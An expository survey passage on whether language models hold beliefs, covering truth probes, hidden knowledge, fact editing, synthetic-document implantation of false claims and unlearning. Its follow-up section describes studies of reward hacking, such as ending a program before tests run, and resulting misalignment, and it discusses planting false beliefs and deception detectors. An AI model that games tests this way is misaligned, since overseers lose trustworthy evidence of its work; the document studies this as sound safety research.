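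The consistency method did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved very low losses, but their accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest possible score when researchers can choose which end of the scale means "true". In two of the three layers, the probes averaged at least 0.97 on the original statements and less than 0.04 on the negated ones. These probes had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. However, Levinstein and Herrmann used short sentences and their negations, while Burns and colleagues had used longer texts with opposite answers, so this wasn't an exact replication.

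### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that adding more kinds of sentence to the training data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can confidently label a statement only if its truth is settled, and such statements are usually also widely believed, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected any of these properties would score almost as well as one that detected truth. It might even score better if some labels were wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell labeled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but disputable.

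Researchers ultimately want to use probes on questions whose answers they don't know. A probe that had learned to detect what people commonly say would be least reliable where common opinion was wrong. The consistency method doesn't need labels, but common beliefs can also satisfy its logical rule.

A probe's probabilities also needn't be the model's degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle always predicts share prices wrongly. She can forecast prices well by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he still invests according to his own. The consistency method also trains probes to give extreme probabilities, even if the model is unsure. A probe that gave 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" would have a total loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001.

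Levinstein and Herrmann cite three conditions that Jacqueline Harding sets for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

### Later evidence for a general truth direction

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark were more optimistic. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they used visualisations, probes and interventions to argue that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements along a line. They found this direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that truth probes generalise well, including to logical transformations of the statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues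 developed a classifier that accounts for negation, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it was 94 per cent accurate on clear-cut truths and falsehoods.

The results may conflict because the truth direction changes as a statement passes through the network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always ranked the false statement higher. From the fourth of 32 layers onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. Probes from the middle layers also ranked negated statements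 correctly, although they had never trained on any.

This suggests that the network first represents something like whether the city and country belong together, and only later whether the whole sentence is true. This order doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since their probes failed in late layers. But they studied an older model, used a different kind of probe and read the activations one token earlier.

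Poulis and colleagues also found limits that negation doesn't explain. They wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a different form than for the shorter ones. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one. These results count against uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for treating an internal representation as a belief. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

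In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones across many kinds of truth, and others that did so for only one kind. A probe trained on one kind often failed on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. A model might therefore have a general representation of truth that a probe misses because a narrower one also fits the probe's training statements.

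### Changing the answer by changing the activations

Harding's second condition requires the network to use the representation. Researchers test this by moving the activations along a truth direction and seeing whether the output changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early method by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a probe for each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. They then shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes towards the average for true statements. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that such interventions can make a model answer correctly where it previously failed.

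A change in the output is hard to interpret without a control, because any large enough disturbance to a network will change something. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore compared the effect on a correct word with the effect on a random one. For example, after a model had read "The city of Riga is in", they would shift its activations towards truth and then away from it, each time measuring the change in the probability of "Latvia" and of an unrelated word. They counted an effect on "Latvia" only if it exceeded the effect on the unrelated word.

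They did this with 16 models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. At the strongest setting, directions from their own probe had an extra effect of 0.44 standard deviations on the correct word, compared with 0.16 for directions found by subtracting averages. A direction from Bürger and colleagues' method had an effect of 0.41, although probes using that method transferred poorly to other topics, so a direction can influence answers without being a general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues found that narrow directions changed models' outputs more effectively than general ones.

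These interventions are the best evidence that models use something related to truth. They don't show that it is truth itself, because shifting the activations towards "commonly said to be in" would also make "Latvia" more likely.

### Statements about which a model has no view

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's main criticism is that most probes allow only two verdicts. Someone who has never heard of a place neither believes nor disbelieves that it is in a certain country. They therefore wrote statements about places, medicines and words that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They also added a procedure that let the older probes return no verdict.

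The older probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. They also did much worse on topics outside their training data, and in some settings asking the model directly worked better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that added a third category, "neither", and examined every token instead of only the last. It was more accurate and transferred better. Its directions for truth and falsehood weren't exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

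However, the third category may partly reflect strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers should check the invented statements against more natural examples. One could be "Ouagadougou has an even number of trees", which contains only familiar words but which nobody has a view on.

Even a probe with the right categories could depend on how researchers present a statement. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes perform worse when the presentation of a statement changes superficially, even for models that usually answer correctly on standard tests. This fits the behavioural finding that models answer differently when a question is reworded.

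### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

Deciding whether one answer is true is different from knowing the answer to a question. A model might represent "Bamako is the capital of Burkina Faso" as false without representing any other city as the capital. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define a model's knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and score them all:

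K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on the method used to score the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use any of the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if K, averaged over many questions, is clearly higher under some internal score than under every external score.

The researchers tested three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote books. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and generated one more by always choosing the most likely next token. They added the correct answer if it was missing, and used another language model to mark each answer as right or wrong. They computed the internal score with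 a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that it couldn't learn the test answers from its labels.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B produced these results with two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones:

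| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to check an answer, which in Llama revealed much that the model was unlikely to generate.

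For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 answers sampled at random from the model was correct. This is also some evidence that the probe had not simply learned to favour likely answers, which it might have done because its correct training examples were the model's likeliest answers and its incorrect ones were sampled at random. A probe that favoured likely answers would have given low scores to correct answers that the model never produced.

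The definition requires the internal score to exceed every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the external scores weren't, so some of the gap may come from that training.

### Unexpressed belief or retained information

Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden knowledge to a word on the tip of the tongue. A reader may be unable to recall who wrote a novel but recognise the name at once in a list. We would naturally say that she believed all along that this person wrote it and only had trouble recalling the name. On this reading, Gemma believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58, but something in how it generates text prevents it from giving that answer.

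On the other reading, the model retains information that never becomes a belief. A blood test can show that a woman is pregnant before she suspects it, so her blood carries information that she doesn't yet believe. A probe might similarly extract information that the network itself never puts together. Unlike the pregnant woman, the reader in the library recognises the name herself, whereas the probe does the recognising for Gemma.

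A high K also doesn't require commitment to an answer. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, barely more than the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group". These scores aren't the model's degrees of belief, but they show that a probe can put every pair in the right order without strongly favouring any answer. Similarly, a quiz contestant can rank four unfamiliar names correctly from a faint sense of familiarity without believing that any of them is the answer.

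The main difficulty for the belief reading is that belief should guide inference and action. Hidden knowledge is, by definition, information that a model's activations contain but its token probabilities don't fully reflect. The larger this gap, the less the information affects what the model says, and the weaker the case for calling it a belief. A representationalist could reply that a belief may fail to affect one kind of answer and still be available for other reasoning, but would need to find a task in which the model relied on the hidden fact. If a model never gives an answer but endorses it when asked to check it, a dispositionalist would probably consider this an in-between case. If the model didn't endorse the answer either, a dispositionalist would have little reason to attribute the belief.

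The case for belief is stronger for ordinary facts such as the capital of Burkina Faso. Models state these readily, probes can find an internal signal that distinguishes them from falsehoods, and altering that signal changes the answer. It remains unclear whether the signal represents truth or common opinion.

### What a probe can elicit

If what a model stores is belief, a good probe should classify as true whatever the model takes to be true, including its mistakes. Suppose a model consistently names Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso and sends letters for the government there. A probe that read the model's beliefs would classify "Bobo-Dioulasso is the capital of Burkina Faso" as true. Researchers would label the statement false, however, and training would reward the probe for matching their label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise probes because the labels record what people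 know rather than what the model has learned. If a probe accurately classified statements that the model gets wrong, that would suggest it wasn't reading the model's beliefs. To test this, researchers need falsehoods that a model reliably acts on, and one way to get them is to implant them.

If a model stores facts as memory without belief, a probe may find only what researchers can retrieve from the model. This could still be useful to someone who only wants correct answers, whether or not the model believes them. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's 1,000 answers to each question, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

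Using a probe to predict what a model will do requires more evidence. The probe's readings would have to predict where the model sends the letter, including when its stated answer doesn't, and changing the activations would have to change the destination. Poulis and colleagues leave the relation between truth directions and models' behaviour to future work. Without such evidence, a probe can't serve as a lie detector. If it detects "Ouagadougou" while the model outputs "Bobo-Dioulasso", the model may be concealing a belief, but it may also have failed to retrieve the name, or the probe may have detected only what most people say.

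## Editing experiments that replace one fact with another

Researchers can change a fact in a language model and see whether the rest of what it says and does changes to match, as with a belief, or stays the same, as with an entry in a table. For example, someone who came to believe that the government of Burkina Faso had moved to Bobo-Dioulasso would change her answer to a quiz question, address letters to the government there, and expect foreign embassies to follow. Correcting the city in a printed table of capitals would leave the book's chapter on embassies unchanged.

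The test is imperfect. People often miss the consequences of what they believe, so a model that misses some might still have a belief. A model might also get an implied fact right only because the editing process trained it on that fact.

### Editing as belief revision

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) treated editing as updating a model's beliefs. They used "belief" in an undemanding sense, following Daniel Dennett, who argued that people might as well call a raccoon's information about its surroundings a belief. They preferred the word to "knowledge" because a model can contain a lot of knowledge for its users without knowing anything itself.

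Researchers trained models with only about 100 million weights to judge claims or answer questions, then tested them. Some claims came in pairs in which the first implies the second, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model judged the first claim correctly, it was also right about the second 86 per cent of the time. But a model that denies vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, and the models followed this rule only 16.5 per cent of the time.

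The researchers then corrected claims that the models had wrongly judged false. Their own editing method corrected every claim. Accuracy on the implied claims rose from 58 to 75.5 per cent, so the corrections carried over to some of them. After ten corrections in a row, accuracy on implied claims was only about 50 per cent with this method and 61 per cent with ordinary training.

Edits also changed models' answers to unrelated questions. After a single edit to a fact such as which award a scientist won, models kept their previous answer to an unrelated question, such as where she studied, less than half the time. To study these side effects, Hase and colleagues changed thousands of claims one at a time and recorded which other judgements changed. They could see no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't.

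The models therefore had some of the structure of belief but lacked much of it. However, on one set of questions, models gave matching answers to different wordings of the same question 61 per cent of the time before a correction and 95 per cent afterwards. An edit can apparently make a model's answers more consistent.

### Rewriting a single association

Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to the middle feed-forward layers, also developed a method of editing those layers called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. As explained earlier, a feed-forward layer activates many key-value pairs to different degrees and adds up their values. Let **a** be the list of activation strengths that a name such as "Burkina Faso" produces, and let W be the grid of numbers whose columns are the values. The layer's output is then W**a**. ROME first searches for an output **v** that would make the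 network give the new answer. It then replaces W with

W′ = W + (**v** − W**a**)(C⁻¹**a**)ᵀ / (**a**ᵀC⁻¹**a**)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C describes which activation patterns occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces the edit's effect on patterns that other names produce.

Suppose a layer has only two pairs and outputs two scores, the first for Ouagadougou and the second for Bobo-Dioulasso. "Burkina Faso" produces the pattern (1, 0), and "Mali" produces (1, 1). The columns of W are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the output is (3, 0) for Burkina Faso and (0, 0) for Mali. The editor wants the output for Burkina Faso to be (0, 3), which requires adding (−3, 3) to it.

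If the two names are equally common, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), C⁻¹**a** is (1, −1), and the denominator is 1. ROME therefore adds (−3, 3) to the first column and subtracts it from the second, giving the new columns (0, 3) and (0, −3).

| Name | Output before | After ROME | After the same edit, ignoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Mali | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−3, 3) |

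Without C, the edit would have made Bobo-Dioulasso a likely answer for Mali too. A real network has too many patterns for an edit to leave them all unaffected, so the formula only keeps the total disturbance small.

Meng and colleagues found that such edits usually carried over to rewordings of the same question. But the formula changes only what the layer returns for one name, so any effect on answers about embassies or letters has to come from the way later layers use the new output. The formula also does nothing to make the network answer "Burkina Faso" when asked which country has its capital at Bobo-Dioulasso.

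*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and three co-authors, found that causal tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. Hase and his co-authors compared where tracing located a fact with how well edits to different layers changed it. Edits often worked at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. This cast doubt on the idea that tracing had found where facts are stored, which ROME's success had seemed to confirm.

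One explanation is that an edit can override a stored fact without changing it. The model would then keep both the old association and a new one that usually determines its answer. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer or that the old fact is gone.

### Testing the implications of an edit

Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced a more thorough test of implied facts in 2023. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and checks six things after each one. For the move to Bobo-Dioulasso, the checks would look roughly like this:

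- **Logical generalisation:** the model gives facts that follow directly, such as which country Bobo-Dioulasso is the capital of.
- **Compositionality, in two forms:** it combines the edit with other facts, for instance to name the river nearest to Burkina Faso's capital, or the capital of the country where a certain film festival takes place.
- **Subject aliasing:** it gives the new answer when the question uses another name for the country.
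- **Preservation:** it keeps other correct answers where a question has several, as when someone gains a new sibling but keeps the old ones.
- **Relation specificity:** it leaves the country's currency and language alone.

The editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested failed to make consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the context scored best, but this leaves the weights unchanged.

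More recent scores are hard to interpret. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to 100 edits, using two diffusion language models. For edits that succeeded under both conditions it compared, one model passed a third of the logical generalisation tests and the other passed half. But these figures come from only nine and eight edits respectively, because the benchmark skips edits that fail on the original question and has no logical generalisation test for some facts. The scores give little reason to think the problem is solved, but they can't show how good the best current editors are.

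### Writing a world in which the claim is true

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge that a model learned in ordinary pre-training. It measures this by whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it internally as it does true statements. These tests demand much more than the right answer to a question that the claim implies.

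They chose 24 false claims in four classes:

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some recent news |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
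| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. They then tried three ways of implanting the claims in Llama 3.3 70B.

The first was a system prompt, the instructions a developer puts at the start of the context. Another model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME. It makes only changes that should leave other stored facts intact, as ROME's change did for Mali in the worked example. Because AlphaEdit handles one simple association at a time, the researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims.

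The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training the model being edited to predict this text. They put a short marker before each synthetic document to make that model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

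### Applying the claim in new tasks

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The researchers asked the edited models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. None of these requests mentioned the claim. The researchers used another model to classify each answer as closer to the false claim or to the truth, and left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

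Both the system prompts and the synthetic documents made models use the false claims widely, though less often in practical tasks when the claims were egregiously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, partly because the claims were long and complex, which made them hard to express as links between a subject and an object. It might do better with a simpler claim, such as which city is a country's capital.

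Success with false claims about events after the training data ended is less impressive, because the unedited model often gave the false answer anyway. The researchers chose events that were surprising when they happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more plausible.

These results may not show inference, because the synthetic documents described some consequences of each claim. The model may have read about hot bakery kitchens rather than worked out that they would be hot. This is less likely for the estimates more distantly related to the claims. Models trained on English documents also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that fitted the false claims.

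Models used the claim much more widely when the training documents were varied. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description, models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that needed the claim indirectly. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that varied biographies made facts available for questions, but here the paraphrases did that too. Direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference between something like a memorised answer and something more like a belief.

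### Holding to the claim under pressure

The system prompts were poor at maintaining false claims once the researchers challenged the models. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. They then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer with what it actually believed. The model with a system prompt gave the true result, while the model trained on documents repeated the false one and added that the vote had immediately triggered a six-week abortion ban.

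Slocum and colleagues also asked models to find the error in a text that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on documents stuck to most of the claims, except for some egregious ones, and often tried to persuade the opposing model.

Another experiment tested whether these models were only playing along. The researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it mostly stopped pretending when they set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about earlier events, the model trained on documents kept giving the false answer far more often than the unedited model did. This is good evidence of commitment, because one difference between believing something and supposing it is how much a person will risk on it.

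Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and varied how long and how critically it reasoned. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450 °F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time for any class of claims. The researchers capped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that, so the result is weak evidence about models that can reason usefully for much longer. The researchers also suggest that developers haven't trained models to question their own firm beliefs.

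### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Researchers trained one of the edited models on thousands of documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under this false law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the pull between them to an eighth, instead of the actual quarter. The model used the false law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error.

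The model may have believed the law and still named it as false, because it had been told that the text came from a model with false beliefs. It may have picked the claim it was least sure of. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure of each of four claims in a text and 90 per cent sure of a fifth. If she learns that exactly one is false, she should think there is a 73 per cent chance that it is the fifth, even though she believed that claim a moment ago.

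This explanation probably isn't enough. When the researchers showed models the complete true and false accounts side by side, without saying that either came from a mistaken model, the models seldom chose the false account for egregious claims. Pretence also remains possible for these claims, because the experiment with harmful answers clearly separated belief from pretence only for the more plausible ones.

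It seems more likely that the model retained both laws and that the task affected which one it used. Training had taught it to use the false law on gravity problems but had not removed everything else it had learned about orbits, tides and Newton. It would use that knowledge when asked to look for errors. Similarly, a student who has practised with a misprinted formula might use it throughout her homework, then notice the mistake at once when marking a friend's. She would have retained the correct formula all along, but there is no clear answer to whether she believed the wrong one while doing her homework.

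A dispositionalist can call the model an in-between case because its dispositions are mixed. A representationalist would say that it has two conflicting representations and would ask whether either functions as a belief. Frise's account also fits quite well. If people accept or reject stored content only when they retrieve it, the same content might be accepted when the task is to calculate and rejected when the task is to criticise.

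A developer can't conclude that a model's belief has changed just because the model uses the new fact in inference. In this case, an engineer who tested only the model's calculations would have called the edit a complete success.

### The implanted claims inside the network

Researchers can implant false claims in a model to test whether a probe tracks what the model takes to be true or what is actually true. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe marked the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

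Synthetic documents made the probes read most false claims as true, outside of the egregious ones. This is some evidence that the probes track what the model treats as true rather than what is true. But system prompts had the same effect on the probes, and models abandoned the prompted claims as soon as anyone challenged them. A probe reading of "true" therefore doesn't distinguish a claim the model will defend from one it has adopted for a single conversation.

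The researchers then ran a harder test, implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and adding 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the sixtieth. They included the true implanted claims so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training. It still identified most of the false ones. Among the false claims implanted with documents, the probe missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

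So the network often represented an implanted falsehood a little differently from a truth, though not necessarily because it disbelieved the falsehood. When the researchers examined what one such probe relied on, they found components that responded to hypothetical situations, which might suggest that the model treated the claims as hypothetical. But other components responded to whether something was normal or unusual, and the synthetic documents contained many more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up the tone of the documents.

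### Learning from documents marked as false

A believer should give less weight to a document that says its own contents are false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every synthetic document saying that someone had written it to give language models a false belief. In another version, the notice also identified the untrue parts. The notices weakened the effect of training only for the egregious claims. When asked about such a document, models readily recognised that it wasn't trustworthy, but training on it still changed their answers.

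Results were also much the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The behavioural tests found that a source's credibility affects a model's answer when the model reads the claim in its context, but credibility seems to have little effect on what the model learns from documents during training.

This counts against one of the four marks of belief, response to evidence, at least when the model is forming the state. Models aren't entirely different from people in this respect, since people in Mikell and Powell's experiments drew inferences from statements on a list that they knew was partly false. But few people would be convinced by reading 40,000 articles that each began with a warning that it was fabricated.

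The researchers did prevent the belief when they trained a model on conversations in which its instructions said the claim was false and told it to pretend otherwise. The model no longer gave the false answer once they removed the instructions. Training can evidently teach a model to act as if a claim is true without making it believe the claim in other contexts.

The edited models' belief in the implanted false claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. When the search returned a false account instead, the unedited model's beliefs shifted about as much, toward claims it had previously treated as false. In this test, implanted claims behaved like ordinary knowledge, as belief depth requires, though both were rather easy to dislodge.

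### Follow-up studies in 2026

Synthetic documents have become a common tool in AI safety research. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers use them to build models with known flaws, test safety measures and instil values. These uses make it more important to know whether an implanted claim lasts.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would influence what a model learned later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents the wider bad behaviour, presumably because hacking no longer implies anything bad about the model's character.

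Jose and Stastny used about 56,000 documents to try to teach Llama 3.3 70B in advance that reward hacking is a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model passed tests of belief depth adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial questions and debate. It then learned to reward hack, and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

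A different set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its results. The base model had no such link, but models trained on these documents did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, synthetic documents can add an association but do not easily override one established in pre-training.

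The model's assertions had changed, but an older association still governed what it learned. Gendler describes a similar case in humans, in which someone sincerely rejects a stereotype but still responds to faces in line with it. However, the study used one model and one training environment, and the implanted claim was closer to a value judgement than to a fact about a capital. The documents might also have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour by mentioning the two together so often.

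In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for a way to avoid a new training run for every false fact. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a labelled part of the prompt. They then put an unfamiliar false fact in the same place. They counted a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

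This is an odd measure of belief, because a pupil who says her teacher taught her the speed of sound doesn't believe it any less. But the measure does help distinguish a model that relies on a claim from one that is following instructions. Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the network for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model answered. These signs were common when the original model read a false fact and rare in the trained model. Even so, the trained model gave up its claims under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

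In the same comparison, models that had undergone ordinary synthetic document finetuning on one false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Such an edit may get a model to accept a single falsehood partly by weakening its general ability to tell what is real.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a problem that all of these studies share. Researchers can control which documents a model is given, but to find out whether the model believes them, they have to use the same tests they would use for any other belief. They therefore can't use an implanted claim as a known belief to check whether those tests work.

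### The missing standard of correct revision

A test of implied facts requires knowing what those facts are. In 2024, Hase, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and others argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about how a rational agent should revise her beliefs.

An instruction to make Bobo-Dioulasso the capital of Burkina Faso doesn't specify whether the government moved there last month or the city was always the capital. If the government just moved, Ouagadougou probably still has most of the ministries, and the model should still say that it was the capital in 2020. If Bobo-Dioulasso was always the capital, much of the country's history needs rewriting. Two editors could therefore produce different answers about the ministries and both be right.

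An editing request also usually omits the evidence for the change. Someone who hears that a capital has moved will consider who told her and how likely it is, and she may refuse to believe it. An editor wants the new fact to replace the old one regardless of what else the model learned in training. That is a reasonable way to update a record, but it is odd to demand it of a rational believer. If a language model can write as many different characters, it is also unclear whose beliefs an edit should revise.

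To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch in a small artificial setting. They generated the training text from a database of facts about people, in which some facts made others more likely. They could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, would conclude from the same text and a new statement.

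For example, suppose 60 per cent of art school graduates in the text are painters, but only 5 per cent of engineering graduates. An agent was certain that a woman had studied engineering. New evidence makes her 90 per cent confident that the woman went to art school instead. Her probability that the woman is a painter should rise from 0.05 to

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

The edited language model did not meet this standard. Edits changed the probability of the targeted statement but did not correctly change the probabilities of related statements, so the model's probabilities were no longer consistent with each other. A vague request can't explain the failure here, because the correct answer follows from the text. Such an edit resembles a changed entry in a table more than a changed belief, although the model was very small and each edit was a single statement.

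No such calculation is available for real facts. Slocum and colleagues work around this by describing the imagined world at length, including what an inverse-cube law would mean for the length of the year. The description specifies which revision the editor wants, but it doesn't show that a rational agent would have made that revision, and the editor supplies some of the consequences.

The gap weakens the original test for distinguishing belief from memory, because a model's failure to update the embassies' location is evidence against belief only if a believer should have updated it.

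### Updating an answer and updating a belief

Sometimes a developer only needs to change the model's answer. If users of a travel assistant will only ask for the capital of Burkina Faso, the update has to work in all the wordings and languages they use. If they might also name the city and ask for the country, it has to work in that direction too. It must not change the model's answers about the capitals of Mali and Niger. The developer should test all this after making every planned update, because edits that work individually can damage one another. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the old fact remains in the model, and stating the new fact in the context may work as well as changing the weights.

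An assistant that books travel or writes to ministries needs more, because nobody can list in advance every decision that depends on the fact. To show that the model's belief has changed, an update should also pass these tests:

1. The model draws the consequences of the new fact, including some that the editor chose beforehand and kept out of the training documents.
2. It acts on the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as addressing a letter.
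3. It keeps to the fact when asked to criticise a text that asserts it, and when someone disputes it without offering evidence.
4. It gives the fact up when the evidence against it is strong enough.
5. It still applies the fact after further training on other things.

The third and fourth tests conflict, and an editor who aimed only for robustness could produce a model that can't be corrected later. The new fact should be as firm as an ordinary fact of similar prominence, so the editor should also run the same challenges on facts that the model learned in pre-training. A probe that classifies the new fact as true provides supporting evidence, but it can't replace any of the five tests because it also classifies a claim in a system prompt as true.

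Varied synthetic documents come closest to passing of the methods tested so far, and only for plausible claims. A real change of capital would be plausible and would happen after the model's training data ends. But "Ouagadougou" would have appeared in that place thousands of times in the training data, so the update would have to override an established association, which is where Jose and Stastny's models failed the fifth test. The documents should therefore state when the government moved and what stayed behind, so that the model can keep "Ouagadougou" for questions about the past without treating all its earlier training data as mistaken.

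## Removing facts and auditing what a model retains

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model without replacing it. A woman may ask a company to delete her home address, or a developer may decide to remove information about how to do something dangerous. Unlearning methods train or edit the model to do this. Developers usually judge these methods by whether the model stops giving the answer, but it can stop giving the answer and still retain the fact.

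### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose a developer trains a model to unlearn the capital of Burkina Faso, and the model then answers that it doesn't know. The information may be gone. It may still be in the weights, but the network fails to retrieve it. The network may retrieve it and produce a denial anyway. Or the model may retain the link to Ouagadougou but no longer treat it as true.

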